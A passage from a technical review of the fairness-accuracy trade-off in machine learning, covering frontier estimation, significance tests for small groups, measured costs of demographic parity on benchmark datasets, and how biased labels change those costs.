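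Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study what limited data do to this frontier when one linear model must predict a number for both groups. Their main finding is that the cost of estimation falls unevenly. Suppose there is one feature with an average square of 1 in each group, and the outcome rises with it by 1 unit in group 0 and 3 units in group 1. With equal weight on the groups, the best common slope is 2, which adds 1 to the squared error in both. Now suppose that by chance the feature's average square is 1.2 in the sample from group 0 and 0.8 in the sample from group 1. Even if the bank knows both groups' slopes exactly, weighting them by these sample values gives

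(1.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) / (1.2 + 0.8) = 1.8

The added error falls to 0.64 in group 0 and rises to 1.44 in group 1. The average rises only from 1 to 1.04, so a bank that looks at the average would hardly notice the change.

This kind of error grows with the difference between the groups' slopes, and it disappears if the bank knows how the features are distributed, for example from a large set of unlabelled applications. In that case, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting more outcomes from groups with more weight in the objective, or noisier outcomes, or more variable features. If the bank doesn't know the distributions and the groups differ a lot, they recommend collecting similar numbers of outcomes from each. They also give a bound on the estimation error that holds over the whole frontier at once and shrinks as one over the square root of each group's sample size.

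The formulas don't apply to parity, but a bank should still report estimation error separately for each group, and a statement about a whole curve still needs a wider margin of error than one about a single point.

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, showed how to test hypotheses about the same frontier, such as whether a fairer alternative to an existing rule exists. A later version (Molinari and Liu, 2025) adds a correction that limits the effect of errors in the machine-learned quantities. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the method to parity by measuring accuracy and fairness with different losses.

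In the parity version, each rule is a point in three dimensions, given by its error in each group and its signed parity gap. Because lotteries are allowed, the attainable points form a convex set. The test of an existing rule uses a box containing every point that is at least as good on all three measures. The rule is on the frontier exactly when this box touches the attainable set only at the rule's own point, in which case a plane can separate the two. The test estimates how far the attainable set extends in each direction and checks whether such a plane exists. If the data exclude every such plane, a better rule exists, even if the bank has never trained it.

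This frontier is larger than the one between overall error and parity, because it includes rules that favour one group's accuracy over the other's. The theory also requires that the features don't fully reveal the group, so it covers only attribute-blind rules.

Liu and colleagues also consider the case where only some people have labels, such as when a bank has repayment records only for borrowers it approved. The parity gap can be computed without labels, so only the errors are uncertain. For a rule that makes yes/no decisions, they set every missing label to match the rule's decision, which makes the rule look as accurate as possible. If an alternative is still better under those labels, it is better whatever the missing labels are, and the method constructs one that lowers both groups' errors without widening the parity gap. The result requires some observed labels of both kinds for every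 type of applicant, so it doesn't help with types of applicant the bank has never lent to. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet include an application to real data.

### Small and intersecting groups

When a bank looks at combinations of attributes, such as older black women, the groups quickly become too small for a fixed cutoff on the gap to make sense. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a test that changes with group size. It compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's. If the group and everyone else each include at least 30 selected and 30 refused people, the test uses the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses Bayesian inference, with a prior that treats all combinations of rates as equally plausible, and reports a disparity if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

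Suppose a bank approves 70% of all applicants but 4 of the 10 in one group. The Bayesian interval for that group's approval rate runs from 17% to 69%, which just excludes 70%, so the test indicates a disparity. It wouldn't if the bank had approved 5. If a bank refuses 90% of all applicants, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even when the bank refuses everyone in it.

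Ferrara and colleagues compared the test with a fixed cutoff of 10 points on Adult and COMPAS, using 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small group in COMPAS, the cutoff found a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the test never did. For a large group in Adult, the measured gap was below 10 points but clearly not due to chance. For another group in Adult, the test's result also changed with the split.

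Zero is often the wrong value to test a gap against. With enough data, a gap of 0.2 points is statistically significant, and with too little, a gap of 30 points may not be. A bank with a tolerance of 5 points should check whether the interval is entirely below or entirely above 5. If it contains 5, the data are inconclusive. Testing more groups also raises the chance of false alarms. The Adult dataset's categories for race, age and sex produce 40 three-way combinations, so testing each at the 5% level would give about two false alarms even if no group were treated differently. Dividing the 5% by 40 prevents most of these, but makes real disparities in small groups even harder to detect.

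### A procedure for reporting a curve

1. Split the data into three parts, for instance 60% for training, 20% for selection and 20% for testing. If a small group matters, make sure that enough of its members are in the test set.
2. Train the models on the first part, with several random starting points for each penalty weight.
3. On the selection data, discard the dominated models and choose a handful to report. Set any group thresholds here as well.
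4. Score the chosen models once on the test data, and keep all of them even if some now appear dominated.
5. Give an interval for both error and signed gap. Five models have ten intervals, so each needs 99.5% confidence for all ten to hold together with 95% confidence. In the example with 4,500 applicants, this widens the normal intervals from ±1.1 to ±1.5 points for accuracy and from ±2.4 to ±3.4 points for the gap.
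6. Compare two models through the cases on which they disagree. The bank's models A and B have errors of 12% and 13%, and with 4,500 test cases their separate 95% intervals overlap. But if they disagree about 8% of applicants, the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so A really is more accurate.
7. Repeat everything from the first step with new random splits, and report the spread of the results instead of the best points from all the splits.

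The repeated splits show how much a curve depends on the training run and on how the data are divided. They don't replace the intervals, because every split reuses the same people. With the proportions above, any two training sets share about 60% of their records, so dividing the spread over 20 splits by √20 would make the average curve look much more certain than it is.

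## What parity has cost on real data

On tabular records, closing most of a parity gap has usually lowered accuracy by one to four percentage points. On photographs of faces the loss has reached 13 points, while a study of four public programmes found almost no loss. Much of this variation comes from the data, but some comes from weak starting models and from studies that equalised something other than selection rates.

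### Recent tests on tables, photographs and text

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large number of tables. A bank gives it labelled past records together with the new applicants, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, trained such a model, FairTFM, against an adversary that tries to guess the sensitive attribute. They tested it on 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, an annual census survey. The tasks include predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 or has public health insurance, in eight states, with sex, race or age as the attribute. These are averages over all the tasks, where λ is the weight on the adversary:

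| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model), no constraint | 77.0% | 12.1 points |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), no constraint | 74.4% | 11.6 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points |

The first version of FairTFM is 4.1 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, and its gap is 4.4 points smaller. But FairTFM uses a deliberately lightweight network. When Kenfack and colleagues trained that network without the adversary, it was about as accurate on ten of the tasks as FairTFM at λ = 0.7, with a larger gap. Most of the 4.1-point loss therefore probably comes from the weaker network rather than from parity.

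Raising λ from 0.7 to 25 lowers accuracy by another 4.1 points but narrows the gap by only 1.8 points. A bank that may use the attribute never has to lose more than half a point of accuracy for each point by which it narrows the gap, so most of this loss must come from withholding the attribute or from the training method. Some of the remaining gap may be noise. Several tasks compare Black and white residents of states such as Maine, where one group is very small. With 40 people in that group and a selection rate of 30%, even a model at exact parity would show a gap of about 6 points on average.

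On 12 more tasks, from older datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, the same researchers applied the reductions method to boosted trees, with tolerances from 1 to 90 points. Without a constraint, accuracy was 78.0% and the gap was 10.0 points. With one, accuracy stayed between 77.6% and 77.8% and the gap between 6.2 and 7.2 points, with no consistent trend as the tolerance increased. A tolerance of 90 points should have had no effect, so the setting evidently didn't control the gap. The results show that the gap can be cut by about a third with a loss of a few tenths of a point of accuracy. They don't show how small a gap the reductions method could have reached, which weakens the finding that FairTFM reached smaller gaps.

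The largest measured loss is on CelebA, in predicting whether annotators called a face attractive. With a penalty on the dependence between prediction and gender, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 65.1% accuracy and a parity gap of 1.0 point, which are 16.75% and 98% lower, respectively, than for the unconstrained network. These figures imply that the unconstrained network had about 78.1% accuracy and a gap of 52 points. In Chai and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, the unconstrained model had a gap of only 18.6 points, and reducing it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On a tabular task in the *Cauchy-Schwarz* experiments, a simple penalty on the gap reduced it from 8.3 points to 0.3, while accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 65.4%.

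There is less evidence for text. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) used the 2018 language model BERT to turn online comments into vectors, then trained a small network to detect toxic ones. Without a constraint, the network was 68.1% accurate and had a parity gap of 8.2 points for gender. Reducing the gap generally lowered accuracy, as it did for tabular data and images, but the trade-off plots show results relative to the unconstrained model, so they don't give the loss in points.

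### How much the starting gap varies

Han and colleagues ran more than 45,000 experiments on 14 datasets. Before testing any fairness method, they trained ordinary networks on ten random splits of each dataset and measured the gap. On Adult, the gap between men and women was 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7. On COMPAS, the gap by race was 16.8 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, the gap by age was 12.2 with a standard deviation of 6.0, so a favorable split alone could make an ineffective method appear to halve the gap. Han and colleagues advise against using German Credit for fairness tests.

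They also collected the accuracies that earlier papers reported for Adult and found differences of up to 17 points, which they blame on inconsistent data preparation and splits. A loss of one to four points is therefore informative only if the same study measured accuracy before and after imposing parity.

### Income predictions in fifty states

The Adult dataset has dominated this research. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used it. The paper also found that the dataset's $50,000 income cutoff was high for 1994, at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with the original incomes and moved the cutoff. Parity lowered accuracy by much more when the cutoff was near $25,000 than near $50,000, so the standard version of Adult makes the loss of accuracy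 look unusually small.

As a replacement, they released folktables, a set of prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. In one experiment, they trained boosted trees to predict whether a person's income was over $50,000 and tried two ways of reducing the gap between Black and white people. The first sets a separate threshold for each group. The second, LFR, replaces the features with a representation meant to hide race.

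| Method | One national model | A model for each state |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 81.7%, gap 17.7 points | 82.8%, gap 16.9 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2%, gap 0.3 points | 80.2%, gap 0.6 points |
| LFR | 78.7%, gap 16.6 points | 79.4%, gap 14.0 points |

Separate state models are more accurate both with and without parity, so group thresholds reduce accuracy by nearly the same amount in both columns, 2.5 and 2.6 points. The national LFR model lost 3 points of accuracy and closed the gap by only 1.1 points. Predicting a low income for a random 6% of people would have closed the gap by as much and lost only about 1.2 points of accuracy.

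Even the 2.5-point loss looks too high to be the minimum. Black people make up roughly 15% of the two groups combined in the American population. Raising only their selection rate by 17.4 points would change about 2.6% of all decisions, which would lower accuracy by 2.6 points only if every change were a mistake. Well-chosen thresholds change borderline decisions first, and many of those changes are correct.

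The cost also varied by state. Group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model that satisfied parity in its own state could violate it in another, so a bank can't assume a curve measured in Ohio holds in Texas. The year mattered less than the state. When Ding and colleagues trained models on 2014 data and tested them on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell a little but the parity gap hardly changed, and a model that satisfied parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018.

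### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants to estimate how parity in detention rates would affect violent crime and who is detained. They estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years, then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single risk threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, while parity required detaining 30% of each group. They estimated that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime under parity than under the single threshold, and that 17% of those detained would be people the single threshold would have released.

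The 9% increase is similar to a loss of one or two points of accuracy, though it sounds much worse. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants in Broward County for violent offences. The detention rates imply that just over half of the defendants were Black, so about 169 in every 1,000 would be rearrested if all were released. If the court picked the 300 to detain at random, about 118 of these would be free. A useful risk score leaves fewer free, so a 9% increase means at most 11 more violent offenders released per 1,000 defendants. Since the number of detainees is fixed, each extra release of a violent offender also means one more needless detention, so accuracy falls by at most about 2 points.

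The harm is just as large after the conversion, which shows how little an accuracy figure conveys when one kind of mistake results in a violent crime and the other in a needless stay in jail.

### Two studies that equalised something else

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with limited places:

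- mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 American school projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding goal

In one study, researchers gave each group its own threshold, kept the number of places fixed and tested the result on later data. Precision, the share of those selected who were at risk, changed by less than one percentage point in every programme.

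However, Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall, the share of those at risk whom the programme selects. This is the equal opportunity condition, which a perfect predictor always meets. Suppose that 20% of one group and 10% of an equally large group need help, and the programme has just enough places for them. A perfect model selects exactly these people, so recall is 100% in both groups, with no loss of precision. Parity would require selecting 15% of each group. One in three places in the second group would then go to someone who doesn't need help, and overall precision would fall from 100% to 83%. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* also shows that the conditions become harder to reconcile as base rates move apart.

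One of Rodolfa and colleagues' explanations does apply to parity. When a programme selects few people, those just above and just below the cutoff are often about equally likely to be at risk, so swapping some of them has little effect on accuracy. But parity may need more swaps than equal recall does. They expect larger losses in programmes that select a bigger share of the population.

Cruz and Hardt (2023) used equalized odds in the second study, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. For each dataset, they took the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and adjusted its decision threshold for each group. The resulting frontier matched or beat all the other models.

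Earlier papers had often reported that other fairness methods beat threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt blame those comparisons for testing threshold adjustment only at exact equality while allowing other methods some disparity between groups, and for giving the methods different starting models. On the national income data, for example, Ding and colleagues got 77.1% accuracy from logistic regression and 79.7% from boosted trees. That 2.6-point difference is as large as the accuracy they lost by imposing parity, so a fairness method built on boosted trees could beat threshold adjustment on logistic regression without handling fairness any better.

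To remove this advantage, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each constrained model by choosing the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy with no fairness constraint. This shows how good its underlying scores are. They can then set new thresholds on the best scores to meet any fairness tolerance and compare the results at the same level of fairness.

Their curves don't measure how much accuracy is lost under parity, but the ranking of methods probably applies to parity as well. Separate thresholds for each group are also the best rule for parity when the predicted probabilities are accurate. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat threshold adjustment on their datasets, for parity or for equal error rates. Neither study covers images or text, where the predicted probabilities may be further from the true ones.

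### Why the losses differ

These are the clearest measurements of parity itself, including two by Chai and colleagues from earlier:

| Data and source | Accuracy | Parity gap | Accuracy lost per 10 points of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, by gender (*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*) | 78.1% to 65.1% | 52 to 1.0 points | 2.6 points |
| American incomes, by race (Ding and colleagues) | 81.7% to 79.2% | 17.7 to 0.3 points | 1.4 points |
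| Adult (Chai and colleagues) | 85.2% to 83.6% | 17.7 to 3.0 points | 1.1 points |
| COMPAS (Chai and colleagues) | 65.6% to 64.2% | 22.9 to 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

CelebA has by far the largest starting gap. Closing a large gap loses more accuracy per point because, once no borderline predictions are left to change, further changes affect predictions that are more likely to be correct. The starting gap depends largely on how much base rates differ between groups.

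COMPAS started with a larger gap than Adult but lost less accuracy. Rearrest is hard to predict, so many of the model's decisions were already close calls.

Studies that remove only about half the gap report smaller losses. On Adult, halving the gap reduced accuracy by 2% in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) and by about 1% in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026). For numerical predictions, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) found in simulations that removing almost half the gap added about a quarter as much squared error as removing all of it, which is what the quadratic formula predicts.

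The graph-model study also reports that small improvements in parity on COMPAS required accuracy to fall by nearly 33%. Ordinary models are right about 67% of the time on COMPAS, and always predicting the more common outcome is right about 55% of the time and satisfies parity exactly, so parity requires losing at most about 12 points of accuracy. Unless the study rescaled its accuracies, the steep decline is a failure of its method.

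When the number of places is fixed, every correction swaps one person for another, and the expected number of errors rises by twice the difference between their class probabilities. The first swaps add almost no errors wherever the cutoff is, because both people's probabilities are close to it. The programme in El Salvador selected 10,000 of about 300,000 students, an overall rate of only 3%, so closing a gap of a few percentage points affects few students.

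### When accuracy hides the loss

A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies parity, so parity can never take away more accuracy than the model's advantage over that constant answer. When positive labels are rare, this advantage is small. The figures below come from the class shares and unconstrained accuracies in the benchmark by Han and colleagues:

| Dataset | Unconstrained accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer | Largest possible loss |
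|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCensus (incomes) | 94.9% | 93.7% | 1.2 points |
| Bank (marketing) | 91.2% | 88.5% | 2.7 points |
| Adult | 85.4% | 75.2% | 10.2 points |
| COMPAS | 67.1% | 54.6% | 12.5 points |
| CelebA, "attractive" | 78.2% | 51.3% | 26.9 points |

On KDDCensus, a fairness method could never predict a high income and its accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points. A paper could truthfully report that the method achieved parity and lost only about one point of accuracy.

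Dividing each measured loss by the largest possible loss gives a fairer comparison. The 13-point loss on CelebA was about half of the maximum, and Chai and colleagues' 1.6-point loss on Adult was about a sixth.

For programmes that select few people, precision is more informative than accuracy. If precision in El Salvador fell by one percentage point, 100 more places would go to students who weren't going to drop out, and 100 more students who were going to drop out would miss out on a place. Those 200 extra errors among 300,000 students would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

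Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model ranks people. In tests by Kenfack and colleagues, the reductions method barely changed the accuracy of boosted trees, but the chance that a random positive case scored higher than a random negative one fell from 80% to about 70%. The method chooses at random among yes/no classifiers, so it produces much coarser scores. The difference would matter to a lender that sets interest rates by score.

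### Who bears the loss

The overall error doesn't show which group the model gets wrong more often. On Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income. If a model predicts a high income for 11.3% of each group, it must be wrong about at least 19.7% of men, though it could be right about every woman. If it predicts a high income for 31.0% of each group, the unavoidable mistakes are all about women. With perfect information, the second option minimises overall error because men make up two thirds of Adult. More generally, the smaller group's threshold moves further, and a larger share of its members get a different decision.

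In Broward County, parity would free about 10% of Black defendants whom the single threshold would have detained. It would also jail about 12% of white defendants whom that threshold would have released.

Parity can also be reached without helping anyone. In the earlier lending case, the bank that knows who will repay could lend to 20 future defaulters in the second group or refuse 20 good payers in the first. Both choices are the same point on the frontier, but refusing the good payers gives nobody in the disadvantaged group an additional loan. The choices can be told apart only by their selection rates, which are 60% in both groups if the bank lends to the defaulters and 40% in both if it refuses the good payers.

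Measurements of other fairness conditions show that this worry applies in practice. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) compares methods for predicting hair colour in CelebA and reports the difference in accuracy between men and women. GroupDRO, which trains for the worst-off group, narrowed the difference from 6.3 points to 2.2. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.4% for the less accurately classified group and fell from 83.9% to 80.6% for the other, so about four fifths of the narrowing came from lower accuracy for the better-off group. Adversarial training lowered accuracy in both groups and slightly widened the difference between them.

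*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes tests of 60 combinations of fairness methods on four datasets. Combining methods tended to improve fairness and reduce accuracy, and the methods could harm particular groups, especially the privileged one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, equalising false-positive rates can leave both groups worse off than a single threshold would.

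## When the recorded labels are biased

All the curves so far measure error against recorded labels. Suppose a bank's records show that one group repays less often than another. Some of the group's labels may be wrong, which is called label bias. Label bias also arises when a manager underrates women or police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. Another possibility is sampling bias, where the labels are right but the dataset leaves out some of the group's good payers. Or the group may really repay less often. The bank can't determine from the records alone which explanation is true, so it can't know how much accuracy it would really lose by imposing parity.

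*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares the effects of wrong labels and missing people by deliberately introducing both into training data. Wrong labels harmed fairness considerably more. Even with weak label bias, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely was better than including it with biased labels.

### How a measured cost can be a gain

Suppose the two groups are the same size and their true probabilities of repaying are both uniform between 0.2 and 1, so 60% of each group would repay. At every level of risk, 20 of every 100 members of group 0 repaid but are recorded as having defaulted. Group 0's recorded probabilities are therefore 0.2 too low and run from 0 to 0.8. These records look the same as those in the original worked example.

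Without a constraint, the bank approves members of group 0 whose recorded probability is above 0.5, which corresponds to a true probability above 0.7. At exact parity, the recorded thresholds are 0.4 for group 0 and 0.6 for the other group, and both correspond to a true probability of 0.6.

| Tolerance δ | Error against recorded labels | Error against true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 28.75% | 31.25% |
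| 12.5 points | 29.06% | 30.31% |
| 0 | 30.00% | 30.00% |

The measured cost of 1.25 points is in truth a gain of the same size.

Imposing parity repairs only half of the damage, however. The best rule approves everyone with a true probability above 0.5. It satisfies parity because it selects 62.5% of each group, and its true error is 28.75%. Its error against the recorded labels is 31.25%, higher than the 30% of the other rule that satisfies parity. A bank that compares models on its own records would therefore discard the best rule as dominated.

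Requiring parity corrects only part of the bias because it moves both groups' thresholds, regardless of which group's labels are wrong. A bank that knows group 1's records are right can do better by giving group 0's recorded good payers a weight of 2.25, which raises that group's weighted repayment rate from 40% to 60%. The bank then approves members of group 0 whose true probability of repaying is above 0.51, and its true error is within a hundredth of a percentage point of the minimum.

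Often only part of the recorded difference will be due to bias. If group 0's recorded probabilities are too low by b, and the rest of the 0.2 is real, the true cost of exact parity in this example is

0.0125 − 0.125b

This is zero at b = 0.1. Parity makes the bank's decisions more accurate only if label bias explains more than half of the recorded difference.

### Experiments with simulated bias

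Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found the same reversal in experiments. True labels are rarely available, so they used one fully synthetic dataset and one based on COMPAS, in which they treated the recorded rearrests as the truth and added label bias. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and fairness with the ratio of selection rates.

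The fairer classifiers were more accurate than an ordinary classifier when measured against the unbiased labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. They were sometimes less accurate when measured against the biased labels.

In these tests, the two groups' true rates were equal by design. On COMPAS, the researchers had to select the test cases to make the rates equal. When they kept the real difference, enforcing parity lowered accuracy until they had added enough label bias, and then raised it, which fits the break-even point above. Wick and colleagues concede that assuming the true labels are fair can look like begging the question. They answer that a random classifier also satisfies parity, so fair true labels don't guarantee that a fairer model is more accurate.

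Other experiments show that fairness methods can be a poor remedy for wrong labels. In *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021), two such methods had smaller fairness violations than methods designed for noisy labels, but lower F1 scores against the true labels. The lower scores suggest that the fairness methods changed many decisions in the wrong direction.

*How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the experiments by Wick and colleagues and finds that reweighing, one of the methods they tested, corrects sampling bias but not label bias. Reweighing weights the training records so that label and group are unrelated. In the worked example, it moves both groups' repayment rates to 50% instead of moving group 0's to 60%. It produces the same thresholds as parity, so it also leaves half of the avoidable error in place.

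### Which constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when a fairness constraint makes it possible to learn the best rule for the true labels from biased records. They assumed that this rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong about each person's true label with the same probability e. They also assumed unlimited data, with bias only in group 0's records.

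In the simplest case, e = 0. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in each group would repay, and the best rule approves exactly those people.

First, suppose half of group 0's good payers are missing from the training data, which leaves 25 payers and 50 defaulters in that group. The most accurate rule approves a third of group 0's sample but half of group 1, so it fails statistical parity. It still meets equal opportunity and equalized odds, as any perfect predictor does.

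Now suppose nobody is missing, but the records list 20 of group 0's 50 good payers as defaulters. The best rule approves half of each group, so it satisfies parity. It also approves every recorded good payer, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But it fails equalized odds because it approves 20 of the 70 recorded defaulters in group 0 and none in group 1.

With positive values of e, recovery also requires that the labels aren't too noisy and that group 0 isn't too large. Subject to such conditions, the results are:

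| Method, applied to the training records | Good payers missing | Good payers mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Equalized odds | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
| Statistical parity | Fails | Recovers | Fails |
| Weighting group 0 to match group 1's base rate | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

In this model, if group 0 makes up at most a third of the population and e is below a quarter, enforcing equal opportunity recovers the best rule. This holds however many good payers are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correct records remain.

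Blum and Stangl wrote that parity fails under label bias too, but wrong labels don't change anybody's features, so they don't change selection rates. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived the exact conditions for parity. When nobody is missing, these reduce to

1 − 2e > 2rν(1 − e)

where r is group 0's share of the population and ν is the share of its positive labels that the records get wrong. Equal opportunity has the same condition.

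Suppose the groups are equal in size and e is 0.3. Without a constraint, the bank starts refusing everyone in group 0 once 29% of the group's positive labels are wrongly recorded as negative, because fewer than half of its best applicants then have a positive label. With parity, the limit rises to 57%. In general, parity multiplies the limit by 1/r, because the bank could refuse all of group 0 only by also refusing all of group 1, whose labels are right.

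Bias can also build up over time, a case that Sharma and Deshpande study separately. If each round of record-keeping in this example corrupts another 10% of group 0's remaining positive labels, enforcing parity recovers the best rule through the eighth round but not in the ninth.

Under their theorem, parity can also succeed with some sampling bias. This seems to contradict the table because they compute selection rates over the whole population, not over the sample with people missing. In the simple case above, the best rule approves half of all group 0 applicants, including those missing from the sample.

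Wick and colleagues observed this difference in a second experiment, in which they left too few positive cases from the protected group in the training data. Enforcing parity on that data overcompensated and favoured the protected group. Enforcing it on unlabelled data without the sampling bias kept the ratio of selection rates close to 1 and improved accuracy against both kinds of label. A bank should therefore check parity on all its applicants, not only on its past borrowers.

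Exact recovery depends on having no close calls, meaning people whose class probability is near 1/2. In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone's class probability is either e or 1 − e, so the threshold can move anywhere between those values without changing a decision. The worked example has many applicants near 1/2, which is why parity gets only halfway to exact recovery. For populations like that, Sharma and Deshpande let the classifier abstain on the close calls and prove that equal opportunity can recover the best decisions for everyone else.

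### Ideal data on which the fair rule is best

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, consider a different problem, in which the labels are correct but the features are less informative about one group. They mainly use equal opportunity as the fairness criterion, though they say the approach extends to statistical parity.

In one numerical example, exam scores in the advantaged group average 0 for unqualified people and 4 for qualified people, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, with the same standard deviation. Half of each group is qualified. The most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, and they exclude 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people, respectively. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalizes the exclusion rates but raises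 the disadvantaged group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that "ideal" distributions always exist for which such a fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified members of the disadvantaged group would average 0 instead of 1. A cutoff of 2 would then be most accurate for both groups, with an error of 2.3% in each.

The theorem is weak evidence about any real dataset, because almost any rule is optimal for some imaginary data. Dutta and colleagues note that the ideal distributions aren't unique without further assumptions. They suggest choosing the ones closest to the observed data, but those need not be the true ones. The theorem does establish that a measured trade-off is compatible with a world in which fairness and accuracy don't conflict.

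They also show that a bank could reduce the trade-off by adding a feature that makes a group's qualified and unqualified members easier to tell apart. A new feature does this if and only if it adds information about the label that the existing features lack. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property-tax assessments, cites cases in which extra data, or a correction for biased data, improved both accuracy and fairness, where fairness means similar error rates rather than statistical parity.

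### The objection to calling it a trade-off

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that framing the problem as a trade-off relies on contested assumptions. Researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" and rarely about the cost of accuracy, so fairness is what has to be justified. If the labels reflect past discrimination, accuracy measured against them does too, and the curve sets fairness against past unfairness. Cooper and Abrams also object to equating fairness with equal rates, which leaves no room for measures that make up for past disadvantage.

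Cooper and Abrams also criticise the narrow time frame. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumed in their bail study that policymakers want to maximise immediate utility, but jailing someone now may itself make a later arrest more likely. Cooper and Abrams are also concerned about collecting more features about disadvantaged groups, because many of these groups are already under heavier surveillance and disclosure is riskier for some people than for others. Transgender people, for example, may face discrimination when they reveal their gender identity. Dutta and colleagues reply that job applicants and patients often want to provide more information, as in an interview or a further medical test, and that institutions can collect it from everyone.

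The frontier can show that fairness and accuracy do not conflict. If the bank in the worked example had the true labels, its most accurate rule would satisfy parity and the frontier would be a single point. The claim that the framework puts the two in opposition from the start is therefore only partly right. The criticism of the labels is stronger, because the framework treats the recorded labels as the truth, and that assumption cannot be tested with a curve computed from the same labels.

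Wick and colleagues, who share much of this criticism, stress that the earlier trade-off results are still sound and that their own conclusions don't apply where the groups really differ. A curve still correctly describes the trade-off for the recorded outcome, and sometimes the decision maker cares about that outcome itself. A missed payment, for example, costs the bank money whatever caused it. But rearrest is a worse proxy for crime, because it also depends on where the police look.

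Label bias also has to be shown for each dataset. In the worked example, the records are the same whether group 0 repays less often or the labels are wrong. If the bank wrongly assumes bias, it mistakes a 1.25-point loss in accuracy for a 1.25-point gain, and it makes the reverse mistake if it ignores real bias.

### Splitting the cost by its causes

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, divide the added error among the ways the sensitive attribute is related to the outcome. Sex may affect pay directly, with everything else equal, or indirectly, through something it influences, such as education or type of work. They call it a spurious effect when the two are related through background variables that sex doesn't influence, such as age.

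The split depends on the order in which the effects are removed. In the earlier wage example, two equal groups' predicted wages differed by $4 and exact parity added 4 to the squared error. Suppose $3 of the difference is a direct effect and $1 comes from work experience:

| Order of removal | Error added by removing the direct effect | Error added by removing the experience effect |
|---|---|---|
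| Direct effect first | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Experience effect first | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Average | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Plečko and Bareinboim take the average over all orders, known as the Shapley value. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the added error to show which effect's removal narrows the gap most per unit of added error.

They applied this to the salaries of government employees in 2018 US census data. Removing the indirect effect of sex added the most error, while removing the direct effect reduced the gap the most per unit of added error. From this and two other datasets, they concluded that there is almost always a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

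That conclusion again concerns recorded outcomes. If an employer paid women less for the same work, removing the direct effect adds error partly because the predictions no longer reproduce that underpayment. The decomposition can show where to look for label bias, but it can't show that the bias exists. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences both the attribute and the outcome.

### Evidence that could separate the cases

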